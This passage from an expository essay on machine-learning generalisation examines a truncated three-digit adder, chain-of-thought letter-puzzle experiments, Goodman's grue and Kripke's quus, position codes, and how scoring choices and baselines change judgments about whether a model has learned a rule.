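Woydt and colleagues then propose that a successful meta-learning system should consistently avoid unsystematic errors. They count systematic errors as less serious, because these suggest that the system might have found the right rule if it had started from the right assumptions. Unsystematic errors give no indication of how to correct them. So the form of a wrong answer counts as evidence even for critics who deny that networks have learned to combine parts systematically.

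The adder meets this standard perfectly and still can't add four-digit numbers. Consistency may be necessary for having a rule, but it doesn't show which rule the model has.

### Shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested new combinations directly. A chain of thought is the series of steps a language model writes before its answer. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to write such steps for puzzles about strings of letters, usually four letters long.

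The puzzles used two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each puzzle named two operations to carry out in order. For rotation followed by shift on APPL, the model had to write NCCY as its intermediate step and then give CCYN as its answer.

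Zhao and colleagues compared four degrees of novelty:

- **In distribution:** the test used the same pairs of operations as the training.
- **New composition:** the model knew both operations but not this pair. For example, it trained on rotation–shift, shift–rotation and shift–shift, and the test was rotation–rotation.
- **Partly out of distribution:** one of the operations was new. The model trained on rotation–rotation, and the test was rotation–shift.
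- **Out of distribution:** the model trained on shift–shift, and the test was rotation–rotation, so it had never met the operation it needed.

The scores cover the whole output, including the written step. Edit distance counts the single-symbol changes needed to correct the output, scaled so that 0 is perfect. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short sequences the output shares with the correct output, and 1 is perfect.

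| Degree of novelty | Exact match | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| New composition | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Partly out of distribution | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Out of distribution | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The new compositions are a small example of Fodor and Pylyshyn's case. In the example above, the model had carried out rotation as a first operation and as a second, but could not do both in one puzzle. Even the 0.01% it got right seems to be luck. For a string like ANAN, rotation and shift both give NANA, so a model that used the wrong operation would still be right. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible ones, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

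### Right steps, wrong answers

On new compositions, the models' written steps were correct 100% of the time, but their answers were almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a model trained only on rotation followed by shift. Asked to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC as its step. A second rotation would have brought back HUSP, but the model applied shift instead, as in its training, and answered HFCU.

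This helps to explain why the partial scores look so good. Much of each score comes from the correct first half of the output, so it is a poor measure of the answer. The effect was clearer in another test, where Zhao and colleagues replaced rotation with reversal, which writes the string backwards, and asked for two reversals in a row, again a new composition. The BLEU score was 1 for the written steps and 0.19 for the answers, but 0.82 for the output as a whole.

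That test also gives some evidence on the other side, since 9.19% of the answers were correct. If the model had always used shift in place of the second reversal, it would have been right by chance on one string in 26, or about 3.8%. So if the test strings were a fair sample, about one answer in twenty was right for some other reason. This is a small success, whereas the model failed the rotation test completely.

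Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained a model on rotation followed by shift and tested it on shift followed by rotation. Every answer was correct, but every written step was wrong. For APPL, the step should have been PPLA, but the model applied the rotation first, as in training, and wrote NCCY. It still reached CCYN, because rotation changes the letters and shift moves them, and the result is the same in either order.

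The model's earlier success probably came from the puzzle, in which the order happens not to matter, rather than from anything the model had learned about order. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with shift and reversal, where the order usually does matter. Shifting ABCD and then reversing it gives ADCB, while reversing it first gives CBAD. A model trained on one order and tested on the other got no steps and no answers right.

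A model's accuracy can overstate what it has learned as well as understate it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says of larger models that written reasoning improves their accuracy but doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside them.

A completely wrong output can still have a lot of structure. When a model trained on four-letter strings had to rotate and shift IGLLQ, it answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. TYYV is the right answer for IGLL, so the model had in effect dropped the fifth letter, much as the adder drops the fourth digit. The step it wrote out, TYY, was wrong even for IGLL.

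Another model had trained only on the letters A to M. When given NNNQ to shift and then rotate, it wrote AACE as the intermediate step, which has no obvious relation to the input, and answered NNPR. The answer was wrong, but it was the correct rotation of AACE, so the model could still carry out the second operation on letters from its training. These are single examples, so they show what can happen but not how often.

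### Two readings of the same numbers

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a "brittle mirage", because the models reproduce patterns from their training instead of reasoning. The exact-match column supports this for new compositions. People who see structured errors as evidence of learning can point to the other columns and to the gradual fall in scores as the puzzles become less familiar. Their case is strong for single operations, which the models often carried out correctly, but weak for combining operations in new ways, since the models almost never did so.

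Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They prove that, with high probability, a model's average loss on the test, a measure of its error, satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × d + a sampling term,

where B is the largest possible loss on any one example and d is the distance between the training and test distributions. This distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The formula sets an upper limit on the loss, so it can guarantee success but cannot predict failure. When the training and test puzzles have no pairs of operations in common, d is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is more than the loss could ever be. The same is true of an adder trained on three-digit sums and tested on four-digit ones. The theorem is compatible with perfect generalisation in both cases, so the evidence for failure has to come from the experiments.

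In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke makes three objections to the study. The first is that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The second is that the puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or backtrack after a mistake. The third is that the study doesn't compare models with people, who also rely on familiar patterns and struggle outside their own fields.

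The first objection is now somewhat weaker. A revised version of the study includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, further trained on the puzzles. On new compositions, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored 0.01%. But the results provide little evidence about what the strongest models can do, because both models are much weaker than current ones and intensive training on a few pairs of operations may itself have made them rigid.

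The objection about computation matters for claims about reasoning, but not for whether a model has learned a rule. A fixed procedure is a good test of rule learning because everyone agrees on what following it would mean. Lake and Baroni's participants got about four in five sentences right in a task that also required new combinations. Although the task was different, this suggests that people can handle new combinations much better than the models in Zhao and colleagues' study.

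The two sides disagree most clearly about what happened when the models received more training. Zhao and colleagues added a few examples of the new pair of operations and found that a share of about 0.00015 was generally enough for a model to pick up the pair quickly. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it is about 69 examples. They call this kind of training a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar puzzles without giving the model a general ability to combine operations.

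The other reading is that the model must already have had most of what it needed, because sixty-nine examples don't contain the answers for hundreds of thousands of other strings. But quick recovery alone does not prove that the model already knew the operations. In another experiment, models trained only on rotation, with no examples of shift, also learned shift–shift from small amounts of extra data. Models recovered more easily when the new puzzles were closer to the ones they had trained on, which is better evidence of partial knowledge.

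## The view that the model learned a different rule

The first two positions compare a model with the rule its trainers intended. People who hold the third position think this comparison is misleading. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, so a model may have completely learned a rule that nobody intended to teach it. On this view, the three-digit adder has fully learned (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000), rather than partly learned addition. Both rules fit its training data equally well.

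### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented colour word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after that time should be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

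Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" mentions a time only because we start with the words "green" and "blue", so the mention of a time is no reason to dismiss "grue" as artificial. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the chosen time and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. That may be true of people, but a newly trained network has no such history, so its preference for one rule over another must come from how its designers built and trained it.

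Saul Kripke's version of the puzzle, from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is about addition itself. Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers below 57 and now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus". The teaching handout *Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes Kripke's definition, in which x quus y is

x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

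If the sceptic is right, the person should have answered 5. All the person's past sums fit both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus, and Kripke argues that none of the obvious candidates does.

The adder's rule also agrees with addition up to a limit and departs from it beyond that limit:

| Sum | Addition | Quaddition | The adder's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
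| 12 + 30 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 1,349 + 2,705 | 4,054 | 5 | 1,054 |

The philosopher David Lewis thought that addition had an advantage over quaddition, which he called "worse by a disjunction". Adding means doing the same thing with all numbers, while quadding means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. His argument doesn't clearly count against the adder's rule, which adds the last three digits of every pair. For a model whose input has five places for each number, a procedure that uses only three of them may even be simpler than full addition.

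Someone might object that the adder is trying to add and getting it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses a similar case, in which Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. Most people would say that Smith is adding badly. But if Smith's habits determine what Smith means by "plus", then Smith means a different function and 28 is the correct answer. Many philosophers see this as a problem for the theory that habits determine meaning, because they are sure that Smith has made a mistake.

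Smith's answer can be a mistake because Smith intends to add, but the adder has no comparable intention. Its training strings did not include a plus sign that could mean addition, so its answer of 1,054 is wrong only by the researchers' standard. This argument doesn't apply to a large language model asked in English to add two numbers. "Add" has a public meaning, and an answer that leaves out the thousands is wrong by that meaning, whatever rule produced it.

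The third position could also become trivial. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same input computes some function, and one could call that function its rule. Saying that the model learned a different rule is informative only if the rule is short and correctly predicts outputs that nobody has looked at yet.

### How position codes select the rule

The 2024 theory by Xu and colleagues explains why the adder learned this particular rule. The explanation depends on the position codes a transformer uses to keep track of order. Absolute codes label each symbol with its place in the string, while relative codes represent the distances between symbols.

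Number the columns of a sum from the right, so that column 1 holds the units. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two digits in column i, the correct digit of the answer is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + the carry from column i − 1) mod 10.

When a model with absolute codes learns from three-digit sums, its training data for the units, tens and hundreds columns cover all pairs of digits, with and without a carry, so it learns the formula. In the thousands column, both digits are always 0 in training, so the correct output is the carry from the hundreds column, which is 0 or 1, and the model learns to write that. In every higher column the correct output is always 0, and the model learns to write 0.

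Together, these columns give (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ), where n is the number of digits in training. Xu and colleagues do not attribute the wrong answers to a lack of capacity, since transformers can in principle represent full addition for numbers of limited length.

Xu and colleagues state that the model's output in the thousands column does not depend on the new digits. This step in the argument needs more support than the mathematics gives it, because the training data show what to write in that column only when both digits are 0. A model could respond to an unfamiliar digit in any way and still fit every training example.

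Experiments support this view. Xu and colleagues trained a six-layer model on 100,000 sums in which the longer number had four digits, then tested it on sums of up to nine digits. Its accuracy was 100% up to four digits and 0% beyond. The same model's outputs matched the truncated rule 100% of the time at every length. Models trained on longer sums behaved the same way, with the limit at the longest length in their training data.

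Small gaps in the training data can also change the rule. When every training sum added two four-digit numbers, the thousands digits were never 0, and accuracy on three-digit sums fell to 72.6%. Xu and colleagues also consider training sums in which both leading digits are always 6 or more. The leading column would then always produce a carry, so the model would learn to write a 1 in the next place, even for much shorter sums.

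With relative codes, the theory predicts that the model will learn a different rule from the same data. The model represents a column by its distance from the others, so whatever it learns about the tens column also applies to the thousands column. To write a digit, it needs the two digits in that column and the carry from the previous column. If the previous column adds up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if it adds up to 8 or less, there isn't. The model has to look one column further back only if the previous column adds up to exactly 9.

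A model trained on n-digit sums can fail when the previous n − 1 columns all add up to 9, because it has never had to look back through that many such columns. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the probability of this is 1/10ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 100 for three-digit training. Xu and colleagues give this as the limit on how often the model fails on longer sums, but it applies only to a single column. About 15% of random 20-digit sums contain at least one column where a model trained on three-digit sums would have to look too far back.

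Xu and colleagues did not test relative codes themselves. They rely on earlier experiments, including those of Jelassi and colleagues, in which models trained on five-digit sums could add 20-digit numbers. The failures described earlier, on sums with several carries, occur roughly where the theory predicts.

If the theory is right, a design choice about position codes, rather than the training sums, determines whether a model learns addition or the truncated rule. A test within the training range could not reveal the difference, since a model using either rule would get every answer right.

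### When ignoring digits gives the right answer

Xu and colleagues also studied tasks in which a model can ignore the higher digits and still be correct. Addition modulo 100 means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 100. The sum of 1,349 and 2,705 is 4,054, so the answer is 54. A model that drops the thousands gets 349 + 705 = 1,054, and the answer is still 54. But modulo 101, the correct answer is 14, and dropping the thousands gives 44. The dropped thousands add up to 3,000, which is a multiple of 100 but not of 101.

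The theory predicts how often the truncated rule will be right for any modulus p. Let A and B be the parts of the two numbers that the model ignores, so that it drops 10ⁿ(A + B) from the sum. Its answer is correct only if p divides this amount. That happens when A + B is a multiple of

p′ = p / gcd(p, 10ⁿ),

where gcd means greatest common divisor. If the numbers are long enough, about one pair in p′ meets this condition. If they are too short for A + B to reach p′, none do.

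Xu and colleagues tested this on six-layer models with absolute codes, trained mainly on four-digit numbers:

| Modulus | Correct, 5 digits | Correct, 6 digits | Correct, 9 digits | Predicted for long numbers | Match with truncated rule, 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.99% | 100% |
| 150 | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 33.3% | 99.7% |
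| 201 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 91.2% |

The zeros for 201 are a particularly good check. With six-digit numbers, A and B have two digits each and add up to at most 198, so the model should never be right. With seven digits it should be right about once in 201 times, and its accuracy did rise from 0.0% to 0.5%. The theory that the model is just bad at long numbers would not predict this.

The truncated rule describes these models' behaviour very well, but not always completely. For the modulus 201, almost 9% of outputs on nine-digit numbers broke the rule, although the same model was right on 99.9% of four-digit numbers. The unfamiliar digits, or perhaps the extra length, must have affected its answers.

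For 150, the model almost always does the same calculation, which gives the right answer whenever A + B is a multiple of 3. A researcher who saw only the 33% score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned part of the task for long numbers.

Success can also mislead, because the model trained on sums modulo 100 could get longer numbers right without having learned which digits matter. It had some evidence that only the last two do, since the hundreds and thousands digits varied in training without affecting the answer. But the model trained modulo 101 ignored the fifth digit despite evidence that every digit matters, so the first model may simply have ignored new digits too. Whether ignoring them counts as generalisation or failure depends only on the task.

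### Predictable answers that need no knowledge

Regular behaviour outside the training distribution is fairly unremarkable. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches of objects they had learned from photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to move towards a single constant answer.

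That constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. In mathematical terms, it is the value c that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L measures the error. For a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits, with each digit equally common, the best such guess is to give every digit a probability of 10%.

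Kang and colleagues traced this to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Unfamiliar inputs fitted the weights less well, so the signal shrank, especially in the later layers, and the constants increasingly determined the output. They also calculated that if the signal near the end were zero, a network's output would be close to the best constant guess.

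This tendency can be useful. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best choice without seeing the input is to decline, so a network that falls back on its constant prediction declines more often on unfamiliar inputs. But the pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs (those deliberately altered to fool the network), and Kang and colleagues cannot fully explain when it holds.

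Some networks fail in a different but equally regular way. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that a common type of network approximates a curve by joining up straight lines. Beyond the training data, it continues the last line. If it learned x² from values between −1 and 4, it will follow the curve closely in that range and continue in a straight line outside it.

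In both cases, someone could predict the wrong answers precisely even though the network has learned nothing about the new inputs. A rule that closely fits the network's answers outside the training distribution is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless it predicts them better than a constant guess or a straight line would.

The adder works out the carry from the lower columns, and it continues to do so when the thousands digits are new. A constant guess for the thousands digit would be right about half the time in training, because almost exactly half of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 add up to 1,000 or more. The adder falls back on a constant, 0, only in the higher columns.

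Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The adder shows why this criterion is hard to apply. Full addition and the truncated rule would have generated the same training set, and the adder's computation matches the truncated rule. Identifying addition as the real process requires knowing what the researchers intended, and that information is not in the data.

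### Unintended rules in language models

Language models learn from much more varied data, but two different rules can also both fit their training data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues created this situation deliberately in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on about 21,600 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as which country a place belongs to, had its own grammatical pattern. A model could therefore do well by responding either to the meaning of a sentence or to its grammatical pattern and the name in it.

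Shaib and colleagues found that the instruction-following versions answered correctly 92% to 94% of the time with the original wording. When the researchers kept the grammatical pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the models still gave the trained answer 90% to 93% of the time. When the researchers asked for the same facts in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%.

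The study's most striking example is much weaker evidence of an unintended rule than the opposite-meaning questions or the drop in accuracy with unfamiliar patterns. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?", and a model answered "France" to both. But models gave the trained answer to nonsense like this only 13% to 24% of the time. The rate was no lower (24% to 27%) when the nonsense followed the pattern for another kind of fact, so these answers probably didn't depend on the pattern.

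The researchers built the ambiguity into the data, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a rule but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Shaib and colleagues found signs of similar behaviour in existing models, including GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. When the ambiguity is about an AI agent's goal rather than its answers, researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation.

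In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours true rules over false ones. He trained transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

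Krestnikov measured how much of the probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the procedure for making errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrongᵢ)).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors but 48.8% against the consistent false rule. The second score fell slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and the gap almost disappeared when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. In further tests, models of up to about 3 billion parameters scored 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent false rule.

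The preference for correct solutions is modest and depends on conditions. Smaller models showed no preference on the main dataset, even against random errors, although the measure also underestimates small models. In one exception in the other direction, models with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 55.6% of the probability against a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

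How predictable the answers are seems to matter more than whether they are true. In another experiment, a single digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared in training, so a model could learn the connection. The correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one the models had seen, so the fall doesn't mean that they preferred the false answers. Lower confidence in the correct solution could also explain it.

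The true and false rules in Krestnikov's data contradicted each other, whereas the adder's rule and addition agree on all of the adder's training data. But if models don't reliably favour a true rule over a consistent alternative when half the examples support each, there is little reason to expect a model to favour addition because it is true when every example supports both rules.

### How much of addition the adder's rule contains

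People who see structured errors as evidence of learning can accept most of this and still object to the word "different". The rule a model has learned may include most of the intended rule, and calling it different then hides how much of the intended rule the model has learned.

To test this on the adder, we can ask whether someone could use it to build full addition. They could, by splitting each number into blocks of three digits. For 1,349 + 2,705, the adder first adds 349 and 705 to get 1,054. The person writes down 054 and carries 1. The adder then adds 1 and 2 to get 3, and adds the carry to get 4, which gives 4,054. The method works for numbers of any length, and the adder never receives a number above 999.

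However, this test is too easy. A version of quaddition that changed at 1,000 instead of 57 would also pass, because the method never uses numbers beyond 1,000. Passing shows only that the adder is right within its training range, which nobody disputes.

The two rules differ on longer numbers. Given 1,349 and 2,705, the modified quaddition returns 5, which isn't computed from either number. The adder still adds three columns correctly and carries between them. The objection is right to the extent that the adder's rule still performs part of addition on numbers outside the training range.

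But the adder doesn't keep most of addition, because it handles three of the four columns in a four-digit sum but only three of the hundred in a 100-digit sum. Xu and colleagues trained larger models with absolute codes, and these seem to have learned each column separately, since progress on one digit of the answer during training was almost uncorrelated with progress on another.

A model with relative codes is a better example of a learner that has learned most of the rule. If the theory is correct, the model applies the same step in every column and goes wrong only when a carry has to pass through an unusually long run of 9s. Its wrong answers would then be mistakes in carrying out addition, unlike the adder's wrong sums, which correctly follow a narrower rule.

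## How the choice of score changes the verdict

People who hold the three positions agree on what the three-digit adder writes, but not on how much credit its answers deserve. Some of that disagreement comes from scoring, because the same wrong answer can earn no marks, most of the marks or full marks, depending on what the researcher counts.

### Five scores for two wrong answers

The table applies five scores to two wrong answers, one for the sum 1,349 + 2,705 and one for the product 3,128 × 4,256. Xu and colleagues give both as examples. In the table, y is the right answer and ŷ is the model's answer.

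| Score | Definition | Sum: 1,054 instead of 4,054 | Product: 32,768 instead of 13,312,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if ŷ = y, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-digit accuracy | places with the right digit ÷ number of digits in y | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Edit distance | fewest single-digit insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn ŷ into y | 1 | 3 |
| Relative numerical error | difference between ŷ and y ÷ y | 74% | 99.75% |
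| Rule fit | 1 if the proposed rule gives exactly ŷ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

Edit distance makes the product 32768 look like a near miss, since three insertions turn it into the correct answer, 13312768, but it is numerically 99.75% too small. Part of the closeness in edit distance is also coincidence. The multiplier's rule guarantees only the last three digits. The 2 before them is correct by luck, and the leading 3 reduces the edit distance only because the correct answer happens to have a 3 further to the left.

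Per-digit accuracy depends on how the researcher lines up the model's answer with the correct one. The product scores 50% when the two numbers are lined up at the units, but a simple string comparison lines them up at the first digit, which leaves no matching digits. The score also depends on whether leading zeros count. The adder writes six digits, and if all six count, its answer to the sum has five right, or 83%.

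An answer can get closer to the correct sum in its digits but further from it in value. For 4,349 + 6,705 = 11,054, the adder again answers 1,054. It now has four of the five digits right and needs only one more digit inserted, but its answer is 90% too small.

Lining up the answer with the correct text matters even more for long texts. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) asked language models to copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. An earlier scoring method compared each copy with the correct text line by line. For GPT-4o mini, an older model, 74% of the words that this method marked as wrongly changed came after the copy had lost its line structure, where a comparison by position no longer means much. Kutomanov now matches up the words first, then scores separately whether the model kept its place, applied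 the rules correctly and left all other words unchanged.

### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

The best-known dispute about scoring concerns what happens as language models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They said that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such an ability.

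Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the score produces many of these jumps. They start from the assumption that a model's loss on each symbol falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right symbol. If it equals (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative, the probability of getting one symbol right is

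p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

Suppose that an answer has L digits and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

exact match ≈ p^L, and the expected number of wrong digits ≈ L(1 − p).

Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But the exact-match rate rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so most of the improvement seems to come in the last step.

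Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, exact match seemed to jump at the largest sizes, while edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. A larger test set showed that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified appeared under either exact match or an all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

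Later work found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at different points in their training. One of its measures was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, and a perfect one scores 0. The Brier score varies continuously with these probabilities, but both it and accuracy began to improve only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

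Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that neither side had proposed. They trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and those that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would therefore probably have seen a sudden breakthrough.

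They then replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any single digit of the answer, and still found two groups. The split therefore doesn't come from scoring each answer as either right or wrong. But the new score depends entirely on the worst digit, so it doesn't address the other part of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, that requiring every digit to be right exaggerates the change.

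Their second experiment avoids this problem because each answer is a single letter. They reset the last layer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 80 different ways, retrained each version and tested it on MMLU. The models again split into two groups by loss. But the weaker group scored close to 0%, when guessing would give 25%, because those models hadn't learned to answer with a letter. So at least part of the split came from the answer format rather than knowledge of the subject.

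*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. This seems right. The results for different starting points also matter for partial generalisation, because an average of 50% over many runs could come from models that are each half right or from a mix of models that succeed and models that fail.

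Another objection is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the pass rate of computer code as an example of a measure with no obvious smooth substitute. It adds that researchers may find the smooth score only after seeing the jump, so it might not have helped them predict the jump.

### What the formula shows about errors

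Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the digits of an answer are not independent. Their formula, p^L, gives the exact-match rate expected if they were, where p is the per-digit accuracy and L is the number of digits. A researcher who knows p can compare this prediction with the actual exact-match rate, and a gap between the two gives information about where the errors fall.

In sums that include a four-digit number and have a four-digit answer, the adder always gets the thousands digit wrong and the other three right. So p is 75%, but no answer is entirely right. If its errors were spread at random over the four places, it would get 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the answers entirely right, and would get two or more digits wrong in 26% of them.

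Exact match can also be higher than the formula predicts, which means the errors are concentrated in certain answers. If a model gets half of its four-digit answers entirely right and every digit of the other half wrong, its per-digit accuracy is 50%. The formula then predicts an exact match of about 6%, but the actual figure is 50%. Success by class produces this pattern when a researcher reports only averages.

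However, the test can miss structured errors. Smith, the imaginary person from the previous section who always forgets to carry, makes errors that follow a rule perfectly. On random four-digit sums in which the thousands digits add up to between 1 and 8, Smith always gets the units right, the tens right 55% of the time, and the hundreds and thousands right about half the time. That averages 64% per digit, from which the formula predicts an exact match of 17%. Smith's actual exact match is also 17%, because that is how often no column needs a carry. So a gap between predicted and actual exact match is evidence of structure, but the lack of a gap is not evidence that errors are random.

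The choice of score can also reverse a comparison, as it does between Smith and the adder. On these sums, Smith wins by exact match, 17% to 0%, but the adder wins by digits, 75% to 64%. Each lacks one part of addition, and neither score shows which part matters more.

### What a score means without a baseline

The adder's 75% also needs a baseline. A common way to take the baseline into account is

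corrected score = (a − c)/(1 − c),

where a is the model's score and c is the baseline's. The result is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

For the adder, one possible baseline is random guessing, which gets about 10% of the digits right. The corrected score is then (0.75 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 72%. Another possible baseline is a simple program that drops the fourth digit of each number and adds the rest. This program does exactly what the adder does, so it also scores 75%, and the adder's corrected score is 0.

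Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. The 72% compares the adder with random guessing and shows that it has learned something about addition. When the baseline is a program that can already add three-digit numbers, the score of 0 shows that the adder has learned nothing that helps with the fourth digit. The program is the better baseline for a claim about generalisation to longer numbers, because nobody doubts that the adder can add three-digit numbers.

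Baselines also matter when comparing tests in different formats. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (Tan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced EgoGears, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos that people filmed while walking or running outdoors. Many questions have several correct options, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes all of them and no others. A random choice is right 12.6% of the time on questions that compare separate recordings, but only 1.8% of the time on questions about several clips from one recording.

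One model, InternVL3.5-241B, scored 40.2% on the first kind of question and 12.2% on the second. Correcting for guessing lowered the scores to 31.6% and 10.6%. This narrowed the gap from 28 points to 21, so guessing accounts for about a quarter of the original gap.

### Scores for separate parts

A single partial score doesn't show which part of an answer is right. The soft scores for the letter puzzles described earlier had this problem, because credit for a correct written step could hide a wrong answer. Some researchers therefore score each part separately.

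*Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to assess how language models write JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange labelled and nested data. The researchers gave models a shuffled list of 48 records, such as students with their names and grades, and asked them to group the records by school and class. The prompt contained every value and every rule for placing it, so a short program could have done the task perfectly. One score is the share of values that appear anywhere in the output, and the other is the share that appear in the right place.

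Gemma 4 12B, a medium-sized open model, kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Only one of its 24 outputs was entirely correct. The model would seem barely able to do the task if scored by exact match, but close to mastering it if scored by the values it kept. An earlier version of the study, *Where vs What*, found a similar problem in a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which misplaced 35% of the values it recalled on the most complex tasks, even with its reasoning mode on.

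The errors had a clear structure. When one value was misplaced, the other values in its record nearly always moved with it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that about 0.06 records would have moved as a whole if values had been misplaced independently, but they counted 6,293. This is the same kind of test as the comparison with p^L, with a much larger gap. The result also means that the 53.4% doesn't represent hundreds of separate mistakes. Gemma's main mistake was closing a group too early, which put all the records that followed at the wrong level.

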